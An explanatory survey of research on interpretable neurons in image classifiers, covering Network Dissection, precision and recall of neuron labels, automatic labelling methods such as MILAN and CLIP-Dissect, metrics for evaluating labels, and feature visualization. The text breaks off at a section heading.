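# Human-interpretable neurons and circuits in trained vision networks: evidence and methodological limits

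## Neurons, features and circuits in an image network

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "minivan". It computes these scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Some neurons respond mainly to things that people can name, such as dog heads or wheels, although nobody programmed them to. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these neurons respond to, how earlier neurons produce those responses, and whether the network depends on them. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can follow. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) trace this branch back to work on vision models.

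### One image, from pixels to a score

Most of the early work used convolutional networks. Lecture slides by Desai and Li (2025) illustrate their basic operation, a sliding weighted sum called a convolution, with a small example. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A filter is a smaller block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the pixel value under it, sums the products and adds one more number, the bias. The result is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights, such as dark on the left and bright on the right. The filter then moves by one pixel and the network repeats the calculation. A filter 5 pixels wide fits across a 32-pixel image in 28 positions, so the output is a 28 × 28 grid of numbers.

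The network then applies a nonlinearity, which is a fixed function, to each number in the grid separately. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The grid produced by this step, called an activation map, shows where in the picture the filter's pattern appears and how strongly.

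Each filter in a layer produces one map, or channel. If the first layer has ten filters, each filter in the second layer extends through all ten maps. A second-layer filter can therefore detect a corner by combining a vertical edge on one side of its window with a horizontal edge at the top. Most networks also shrink the maps, commonly by max pooling, which keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values and halves the width and height. After one such step, a 5 × 5 filter in the second layer covers a patch of 14 × 14 pixels in the original picture, and the patches keep growing with depth. At the end, the network flattens the remaining maps into a list of numbers and computes a weighted sum for each category. These sums are the class scores, and the category with the highest score is the network's prediction.

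A layer needs few adjustable numbers because each filter is applied across the whole image. Course notes from EPFL give the count as k(f²c + 1) for k filters of size f × f on c incoming channels. The ten filters above therefore need 760, whatever the size of the image. The ten first-layer maps hold 7,840 numbers, but interpretability researchers count ten neurons, one per channel, because each channel applies the same detector at every position. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs at a given position.

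Most early work on circuits studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described it as a 22-layer design that set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. According to Distill, the online journal that published the circuits work, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time.

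### Vision transformers

Many later image networks are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector at the start of the sequence and later predicts the image's class from that vector.

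The network then alternates between two operations, attention and a small two-layer network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each patch vector, each by a learned weighted sum. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to form a weighted average of the values. MIT's *Transformers*, a textbook chapter, describes this as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the data, unlike a convolutional filter, which has the same weights for every picture. The MLP processes each patch vector separately.

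Attention can combine information from opposite corners of a picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers because each combines only neighbouring positions. The vision transformer also has no built-in information about which patches are adjacent and must learn this during training. The hidden layer of each MLP contains neurons in the sense used for convolutional networks. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons in each, or 36,864 in all, and each neuron has an activation at every patch.

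### What training changes

All the weights start as random numbers. Training, in the definition that Fleuret, in *Gradient descent*, gives his students, consists of finding the parameters that minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. For each weight w it computes the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight and moves the weight a little way downhill:

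w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Over many thousands of steps the class scores come to agree with the labels.

An ordinary classifier's loss depends on its scores and, often, on a penalty for large weights. It does not measure whether a person could understand individual neurons, so two networks with the same scores and equally large weights have the same loss even if only one is full of recognisable detectors. Accuracy does not distinguish them either. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out that networks can perform well with quite different sensitivities to shape and texture. Recognisable detectors therefore need an explanation when they appear.

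### Why a single neuron might mean something

A layer with n neurons outputs n numbers at each position. These numbers define a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and any weighted combination of the neurons is a direction in that space. There are infinitely many directions, and it is not obvious why the n directions that correspond to single neurons deserve more attention than the rest.

In a network without nonlinearities they would not. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the argument for two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, which compute f(x) = W₂W₁x. Take any rotation O of the middle layer. Then

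W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x

so a network with weights OW₁ and W₂O⁻¹ computes exactly the same function, although each of its middle neurons now responds to a different mixture. Training would have no reason to prefer one version to the other.

ReLU breaks this equivalence because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), apply ReLU, which changes nothing, and rotate back, we get (1, −1). The direction of the axes therefore affects what the layer computes, and only their order is still arbitrary. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) notes that with any elementwise nonlinearity, neurons can swap places without changing the network's function.

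Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The neurons of convolutional networks and the MLP neurons of transformers have one. The vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer do not, because no nonlinearity acts on their entries individually. According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis favors features that line up with neurons, but features often fail to do so.

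Early studies disagreed on whether features line up with individual neurons in practice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most excited single neurons and the images that most excited random directions, and found both sets equally coherent. They concluded that meaning resides in the space as a whole. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted how many different labelled concepts were matched by the neurons in a 256-neuron layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. When they rotated the layer at random and counted again, the number of concepts fell by 80 percent, though the rotated layer held exactly the same information. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Counting is the better test because a handful of top-scoring images will nearly always have something in common, and Szegedy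 and colleagues themselves conceded that such images do not explain behaviour on the rest of the inputs. However, the count covers only concepts for which Bau and colleagues had labels.

To test how performance depends on a network's basis, Brown and colleagues rotated the first layer of a trained network just before its nonlinearity, froze it, retrained everything after it, and repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The network therefore works better in some bases than in others, but it does not need one particular basis, since networks they trained from different random starting points did not settle on matching neurons.

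Neurons do not always correspond one-to-one with features. A polysemantic neuron responds to several kinds of thing that seem unrelated to a human observer, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to a single kind. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is a possible cause of it.

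### The three claims of 2020

The research programme that studies neurons and their connections in their own right began with *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020). They asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours studying the individual neurons and weights of one network, and they offered three claims to justify the effort.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions (often to single neurons), and that people can study and understand them rigorously. It reports edge and curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1 and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later layers.

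Olah and colleagues claim that weights join features into small subnetworks, called circuits, which people can also understand. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. In a convolutional layer, there is one weight for each relative position. One of their examples spans four layers of InceptionV1, where some neurons respond to dog heads facing left and others to dog heads facing right. These neurons form two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. In a later layer, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. Gradient descent could have produced a cruder detector, such as one that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Such an account can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues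 left that test of the dog-head circuit to future work.

Their remaining claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks.

Olah and colleagues titled their list "Three Speculative Claims" and compared it to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence was uneven. For features, they had long experience and detailed studies of a few neurons, most prominently the curve detectors. For circuits, they had a handful of worked examples, all of which depend on the claim about features, because a weight between two neurons means little until someone knows what each neuron detects. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal and added that circuits research could survive without universality.

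Researchers also use the word "feature" differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define features as interpretable properties that neurons encode. This makes features understandable by definition and leaves open how much of a network consists of them. Elhage and colleagues avoid requiring that humans understand a feature, since a network might represent a property that no one yet has a concept for. They consider three working definitions without committing to any. It is safer to define a feature as any property of the input that the network represents, and to investigate separately whether people can understand it.

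### Selective, describable, used

Someone who reports a "wheel neuron" may mean that the neuron is selective, with high activation for some inputs and low activation for most others. They may mean that it is describable, so that a person can say what those inputs have in common. Or they may mean that the network uses it, so that removing it would change the class scores. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for all three.

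A neuron can be selective before anyone can describe what it responds to, and finding a description depends on who is looking and how hard they try. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that responded quite consistently to something. They eventually worked out that these neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

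A neuron can be both selective and describable without the network using it. For example, a network that sorts photographs of dogs by breed might have a neuron in a late layer whose activation is high whenever the picture contains an umbrella and near zero otherwise. The neuron is selective, and it is also describable if ten people shown its strongest images would all write "umbrella". But if every weight from this neuron to the next layer is zero, removing the neuron would not change the network's scores for any photograph.

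Gradient descent need not remove such a neuron. While its outgoing weights are zero, changing its incoming weights does not affect the network's errors, so training to reduce those errors leaves the incoming weights unchanged. The detector could remain from an earlier stage of training, and only a penalty on large weights would gradually remove it. Equally, a network may rely heavily on a neuron even though nobody can summarize which images activate it most strongly.

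Bau and colleagues state that their score measures how well a neuron's responses match a concept, not how much the layer helps to tell classes apart. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines what a single unit contributes to classification. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka similarly distinguish methods that only observe a network from those that intervene in it. If a neuron responds to umbrellas but has no effect on the output, researchers could discover this by inspecting its outgoing weights or by switching it off and comparing the network's scores, but not by showing the network more umbrella pictures.

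## Matching neurons to labelled concepts

The simplest way to describe a neuron is to look at the images that activate it most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for networks trained to sort photographs into scene types, such as kitchens and forests. They reported neurons that detect objects such as lamps, although the training labels named only scenes. People looked at the 60 images that activated each neuron most, and the researchers counted a neuron as an object detector if more than 75 percent of its images showed the same thing. People have to repeat this work for every new network. In Network Dissection, developed by Bau and colleagues, people label a set of images once, and a computer then compares every neuron in any network with every label.

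### Scoring the overlap

The pictures come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five older ones. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole pictures.

The computer runs all the pictures through the network and records each neuron's activation map. For each neuron it finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions, counted over the whole dataset. The maps are coarser than the pictures, so it enlarges each map to the size of the picture, filling in the values between positions smoothly, and marks every pixel above the threshold. The marked pixels are the neuron's region. It then compares this region with the region of each concept:

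IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

IoU stands for intersection over union. The intersection and union are totalled over all pictures that have labels of the relevant type, not for each picture separately. A score of 1 means the regions coincide, and 0 means they never overlap. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label with the highest score.

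Suppose 1,000 pixels in the dataset are labelled "wheel", a neuron's region covers 200 pixels, and 60 pixels lie in both. The union is 1,000 + 200 − 60 = 1,140 pixels, and the score is 60/1,140, or 5.3 percent. The neuron counts as a wheel detector, although 70 percent of its region lies outside wheels and it misses 94 percent of wheel pixels.

The cut-off is less arbitrary than it looks. Even if the same 200 pixels all lay on wheels, the score would be only 200/1,000, or 20 percent, because the high threshold keeps the neuron's region small. A randomly placed region covering 0.5 percent of the pixels would have an expected score below 0.5 percent, whatever the size of the concept. A score of 4 percent is therefore at least eight times what chance would give, though the method picks the best of more than a thousand concepts, which raises the score that chance alone can produce. A neuron that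 passes the cut-off very probably has some real connection with its concept, but the concept may still describe the neuron poorly.

Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks ranked. The counts are more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how many neurons have a clear meaning.

### Detectors by layer and network

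To check the labels, Bau and colleagues took AlexNet, trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, and first established which neurons people could describe at all. One group of raters wrote descriptions and others accepted or rejected them. Further raters then judged Network Dissection's labels for the neurons that had passed. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, broke the results down by type of concept:

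| Layer | Neurons | With an accepted human description | Of these, colours | Of these, objects | Network Dissection labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 114 | 71% |

As depth increases, fewer neurons match colours and more match objects. The automatic labels also improve, but they are never as good as the human descriptions, which a second group of raters accepted in 76 to 91 percent of cases. The gap is partly due to Broden's vocabulary, which has few words for the simple patterns of the first layer. In one case the method assigned the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

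Zhou and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of five network designs by counting how many different concepts had at least one detector (the number of unique detectors). ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper designs tended to have more unique detectors, but the layers also differ in size, and VGG had the most as a share of the neurons in the layer.

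The number of unique detectors depends partly on layer size. After Network Dissection widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons and simplified the layers after it, this number rose clearly, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few more detectors. The paper suggests that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. Counting unique detectors also allows comparisons between training tasks and between stages of training. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects.

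### Rotating the axes

The count also made the rotation test possible, in which a random rotation of AlexNet's fifth layer removed 80 percent of the concepts. Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can learn to classify equally well from the rotated outputs. They froze AlexNet up to the fifth layer, then reset and retrained the later layers, once with the original outputs and once with rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 percent with the original outputs and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on scenes and on one trained on ImageNet, and both lost many of their concepts.

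Brown and colleagues, whose networks could not recover from a rotation, applied it at a different point, which is why the two results seem to conflict. They rotated a layer before its nonlinearity, which changes what the nonlinearity does. Zhou and colleagues rotated the output after the nonlinearity, just before a layer that begins with a weighted sum, whose weights can compensate for any rotation.

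The test also helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random directions as meaningful as neurons. For the concept "head", the images that most activated the best rotated direction looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset that direction overlapped with heads less than the best original neuron did.

### Precision and recall

An overlap score combines two kinds of error. A neuron matched to the concept "wheel" can respond to things that are not wheels, and it can fail to respond to wheels. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Both count a neuron as active on an image when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of images activating the neuron that show the concept. Recall is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron.

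Take 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show a butterfly, and one neuron with two possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Images above it | Butterflies among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19% |
| Low | 950 | 95 | 10% | 95% |

At the high threshold, the neuron looks like a butterfly detector that misses a few butterflies. Lowering the threshold picks up nearly all of them, but also 855 other things. Both rows are correct, but a researcher who reports only the first figure in the first row leaves out most of the neuron's behaviour.

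Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this pattern in real networks. They recorded about 5,200 neurons in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet while it processed the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. For one neuron in the sixth layer, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies, far above the 2014 criterion's threshold of 75 percent. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and the neuron's activation was exactly zero for 72 of the others.

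A lower threshold finds more monarchs, but false alarms then become the main error. Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold that best separates monarchs from other images, judged by the share of monarchs above it and the share of other images below it. Nearly all the images above that threshold showed something other than a monarch. This is largely because monarchs are rare, appearing in about one photograph in 580. If a neuron wrongly responds to just 10 percent of the other photographs, it produces some 72,000 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits. Such a neuron carries a good deal of information about monarchs, but nobody could find them using it alone.

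The measures also disagreed across whole layers. In the seventh layer, 14 neurons had a precision above 0.9 for their top images, while 1,487 scored above 0.9 on class selectivity, which compares average activations. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's images that activated a neuron more than any image from any other class. The highest share among the neurons they examined was 8 percent.

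They then tested 49 neurons that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in GoogLeNet and VGG, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. The neurons had overlap scores between 0.04 and 0.17. Among the 100 images that activated each neuron most strongly, the share of buses ranged from none to 58 percent, and it exceeded half for only three neurons. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron with the highest overlap had no buses in its top 100, though on average it responded about three times as strongly to buses as to other images.

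This comparison disadvantages Network Dissection in two ways. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" may also contain a bus, and a bus neuron's response to it counts as a false alarm. Network Dissection also scores how well a neuron's activation overlaps with a concept's pixels, so a neuron that responds to rows of windows can score well for buses while responding more strongly to a train. The second point, though, is close to Gale and colleagues' own argument. They accept that such neurons respond to some unknown feature weakly associated with the class, but object to calling them detectors of the class.

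They describe how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector as a matter of terminology. Their more lenient suggestion is that it should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, but none of the neurons they examined came close. A hidden neuron can still be meaningful without identifying a class alone, because later layers combine it with hundreds or thousands of others. For example, a neuron that detects a pattern of orange and black would provide useful evidence for a monarch butterfly, even though the pattern is not visible in many photographs of monarchs and appears on many other things. The label "monarch" would then be wrong about what the neuron detects, and the next problem is to find a better label.

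### Names in free text

A fixed list of concepts cannot supply a label such as "grass near animals". In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) built MILAN, a system that writes descriptions of neurons. For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, they showed three people the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. They used the 60,000 answers to train a captioning network that estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d for the set of regions E. A language model trained on the same answers estimates p(d), the probability of that description regardless of the neuron.

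MILAN chooses the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that are uncommon across neurons. Suppose "animals" has probability 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 across neurons, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning system would choose "animals". With natural logarithms, MILAN's scores are −1.15 for "animals" and −0.92 for "grass near animals", so it chooses the more specific phrase.

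On four networks not used in its training, MILAN's descriptions agreed better with human ones than Network Dissection's labels did, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25 on an automatic measure of text similarity. MILAN still made errors, some of them large. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and for a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes.

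Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without human descriptions of neurons altogether. They used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which can score how well any picture fits any piece of text. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every picture in a collection against every entry in a list of concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the computer records each neuron's average activation on each picture.
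3. The neuron gets the word whose CLIP scores best fit its activations. The standard version looks only at the 100 pictures that excite the neuron most, and marks down words that would fit many neurons.

The images don't need labels, so any collection of images can be used. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

Oikarinen and Weng measured CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on the final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, it labelled 95 percent of these neurons correctly. Even when the pictures contained no dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. Final-layer neurons are the easiest case, however, since training forces each to match a named class. Oikarinen and Weng judged the description a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons.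 They also note that the method ignores where in the picture a neuron is active, and that one word cannot describe a neuron that does different things at different levels of activation.

### Testing the names

By 2025 there were many labelling methods and nearly as many ways to score them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put 18 metrics into a common form. Each metric compares how active the neuron is on each image with whether that image fits the label.

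Their introductory example has six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so the right label is "pet". They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity and therefore swap the names precision and recall. In Gale and colleagues' sense of the words, the scores are:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
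| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" is too broad but has the same precision as "pet", because every image that activates the neuron still fits it. The labels "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same recall as "pet", because the neuron responds to every image that fits them. In the most common human test of labels, people see a neuron's top images and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only precision, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

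Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks. The first removes a neuron's correct label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The second adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. Both changes should lower the metric's score. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90 percent of neurons, in experiments on real networks and in simulations of neurons that match a concept perfectly.

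Only five metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), the area under the precision-recall curve, and IoU. Most of the failures involve rare concepts. For example, if a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images and a label fits those 10 plus another 10 at random, accuracy falls only from 100 to 99.9 percent, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

Intersection over union (IoU), the metric Network Dissection uses, is therefore sound, but the method accepts scores as low as 0.04, which is the problem. Passing is only a minimum requirement for a metric, though. In a further test on neurons with known meanings, correlation was best at ranking right labels above wrong ones. IoU did somewhat worse, probably because it reduces each activation to "active" or "inactive".

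Researchers still use metrics that fail. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a label by generating images of it and checking whether they excite the neuron more than ordinary pictures do. This catches wrong labels but misses labels that are too narrow. For example, the label "black cat" would pass for a neuron that responds to all cats, because images of black cats excite it. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both this benchmark and correlation. In *LINE*, a language model proposes a label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the language model receives the neuron's average activation on those pictures before proposing another label. For one neuron, the early candidates included "pool table" and the final label was "weightlifting".

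One of CoSy's metrics is the probability that an image generated from a neuron's label activates the neuron more than an ordinary image does. Averaged over six networks, LINE's labels scored 0.95 on this metric and CLIP-Dissect's scored 0.84. The average correlation between activation and label over a whole dataset was only 0.047 for LINE and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. These correlations rely on a second model to identify which images fit the label, and its errors lower them. Even so, the gap between 0.95 and 0.047 suggests that the first score should not be read as a measure of how completely a label describes a neuron.

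Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by editing photographs. When they removed the volcano from one picture and the steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those labels fell almost to zero. That is stronger evidence than a match alone, because the rest of the scene stayed much the same. The editing sometimes failed or left artefacts, which made the cause of a change in activation unclear.

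People can judge correlation too, but they have to rate the many images on which the neuron is inactive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that testing one label for one neuron on a full dataset would cost about $600. Their raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time, so if 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a single rater would report lizards in about 1,300 images that have none.

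They reduced the cost by showing raters mostly the images that matter most for the correlation, then correcting the calculation for this uneven selection. To limit the effect of rating mistakes, they combined several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the label was to fit. Together, these steps cut the cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations produced the best labels overall, ahead of newer methods based on language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, so it can show that a neuron responds to several things, some more strongly than others.

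### How far a name depends on the pictures

Even with a sound metric, the label that best fits a neuron on one set of images might not be the best fit on another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats labelling as the reverse of training, because it searches for a concept that fits a neuron rather than a network that fits a human concept. The mathematical limits on how far a network's score on its training examples can differ from its score on new examples therefore also apply to labels.

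For IoU, let m be the number of images on which the neuron is active, the label fits, or both. With |C| candidate labels and independently drawn images, the measured score of every label lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

√( log(2|C|/δ) / 2m )

of its true value. For 1,000 candidates, 95 percent confidence and m = 500, the margin is 0.10. This is a worst-case figure and the usual error will be smaller, but it is more than twice Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Scoring every pixel does not remove the problem, since pixels from the same picture are not independent. A longer list of candidates does little harm, because its length enters only through a logarithm. Rare concepts do much more, because they make m small.

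Accuracy had the smallest error in Yan and colleagues' simulations, for both common and rare concepts, but it is also one of the metrics that failed both earlier checks. A small margin of error is not a reason to choose a metric, because a metric that hardly changes between a good label and a bad one is easy to estimate precisely.

To test how stable labels are, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new collections from the original pictures, each of the same size and with repeats allowed, and relabelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 on each one. They then gave each neuron the smallest set of labels that accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Network Dissection's labels were more stable and more concrete. CLIP-Dissect's varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it found "birding" for one neuron where Network Dissection had missed it. Yan and colleagues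 suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the position of the activation within the picture.

A stable label can still be wrong. In their example, a neuron in a chest X-ray model seems to represent cloudy lungs but in fact responds to the markings of a particular hospital. If the two always occur together in the available pictures, new collections drawn from those pictures will produce the same wrong label each time. Their guarantee that the set contains the right label also assumes that this label is on the list and fits the neuron better than every other label by a fixed margin. A neuron that responds about equally to dog faces and cupcakes has no such label unless the list includes the combination.

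## Images synthesised to excite a neuron

Labelling methods use existing pictures, so they cannot separate things that always occur together in them, such as the cloudy lungs and hospital markings in the X-ray example. Feature visualization avoids this problem by creating a new picture. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the picture strongly activates a chosen neuron.

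### From noise to a picture

The method is gradient descent with the roles changed. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the version that became standard. Let s(x) be the neuron's activation on picture x, averaged over all positions:

1. Fill x with random noise.
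2. Run the network on x and compute the slope of s with respect to every pixel value.
3. Change each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

On its own, this procedure usually fills the picture with fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. The patterns come partly from the network's design. Max pooling, for instance, passes the slope back only to the largest of each four neighbouring values, so the slopes form a grid-like pattern, and every step adds some of that pattern to the picture.

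Researchers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

s(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) measures how unnatural the picture is and λ sets how much that counts. One common choice for R adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. With λ at zero the noise returns, and with a very large λ the best picture is a uniform grey. In between, the penalty suppresses noise but also blurs real edges, because an edge is a large difference between neighbours too.

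### Other ways to suppress the noise

Moving, rotating or resizing the picture by a small random amount before each step does less damage to edges. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so it cannot excite the neuron reliably, whereas a wheel still looks like a wheel after the same shift. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

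They also had the computer adjust the strengths of waves rather than individual pixels. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves (its Fourier, or frequency-space, form), from broad ones that vary slowly across it to fine ones that alternate between pixels. The strengths are scaled so that a step of a given size changes the broad waves more than the fine ones. The same picture still has the highest score, but the search takes a different route towards it, which matters because the search stops long before it gets there. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different kind of picture.

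A learned prior constrains the search much more strongly, by limiting it to the outputs of an image generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. Suppose a neuron responds to an orange and black pattern. If that pattern appeared mostly on monarch butterflies in the generator's training images, the generator may add a whole butterfly, and the neuron would then look like a butterfly detector.

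*Feature Visualization* orders these options by how strongly they constrain the image. Weak constraints avoid misleading associations but produce images unlike anything the network normally processes. Strong constraints produce images closer to the network's usual inputs but allow misleading associations. The strongest constraint is to search existing photographs instead of synthesising an image.

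### What the picture adds and what it omits

Unlike photographs, synthesised images can separate the feature that excites a neuron from the features that usually appear alongside it. If a neuron's top photographs all show cars on roads, the neuron might respond to wheels, windscreens or tarmac. An image optimised from noise should contain tarmac only if tarmac raises the activation. A synthesised image of wheels on a blank background is therefore evidence that the wheels matter, provided that the constraints on the optimisation did not produce them.

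A single optimised image can still mislead. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, but all had fur texture. The photographs that most excited the neuron broadly confirmed that it responds to this texture, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also add unrelated details to the images, including eyes.

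Even several synthesised images that strongly excite a neuron leave out most of its behaviour. They don't show what excites it weakly, although weak responses make up most of its activity on ordinary photographs. They also don't show what inhibits it. If grass suppresses a wheel neuron, the search leaves out grass along with everything irrelevant. Researchers can run the search in reverse to find an image that minimises the input to the neuron's nonlinearity, but this adds only the opposite extreme. Much of a neuron's behaviour can lie between the extremes, as it did for the monarch neuron of Gale and colleagues.

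### Ordinary networks process these pictures differently

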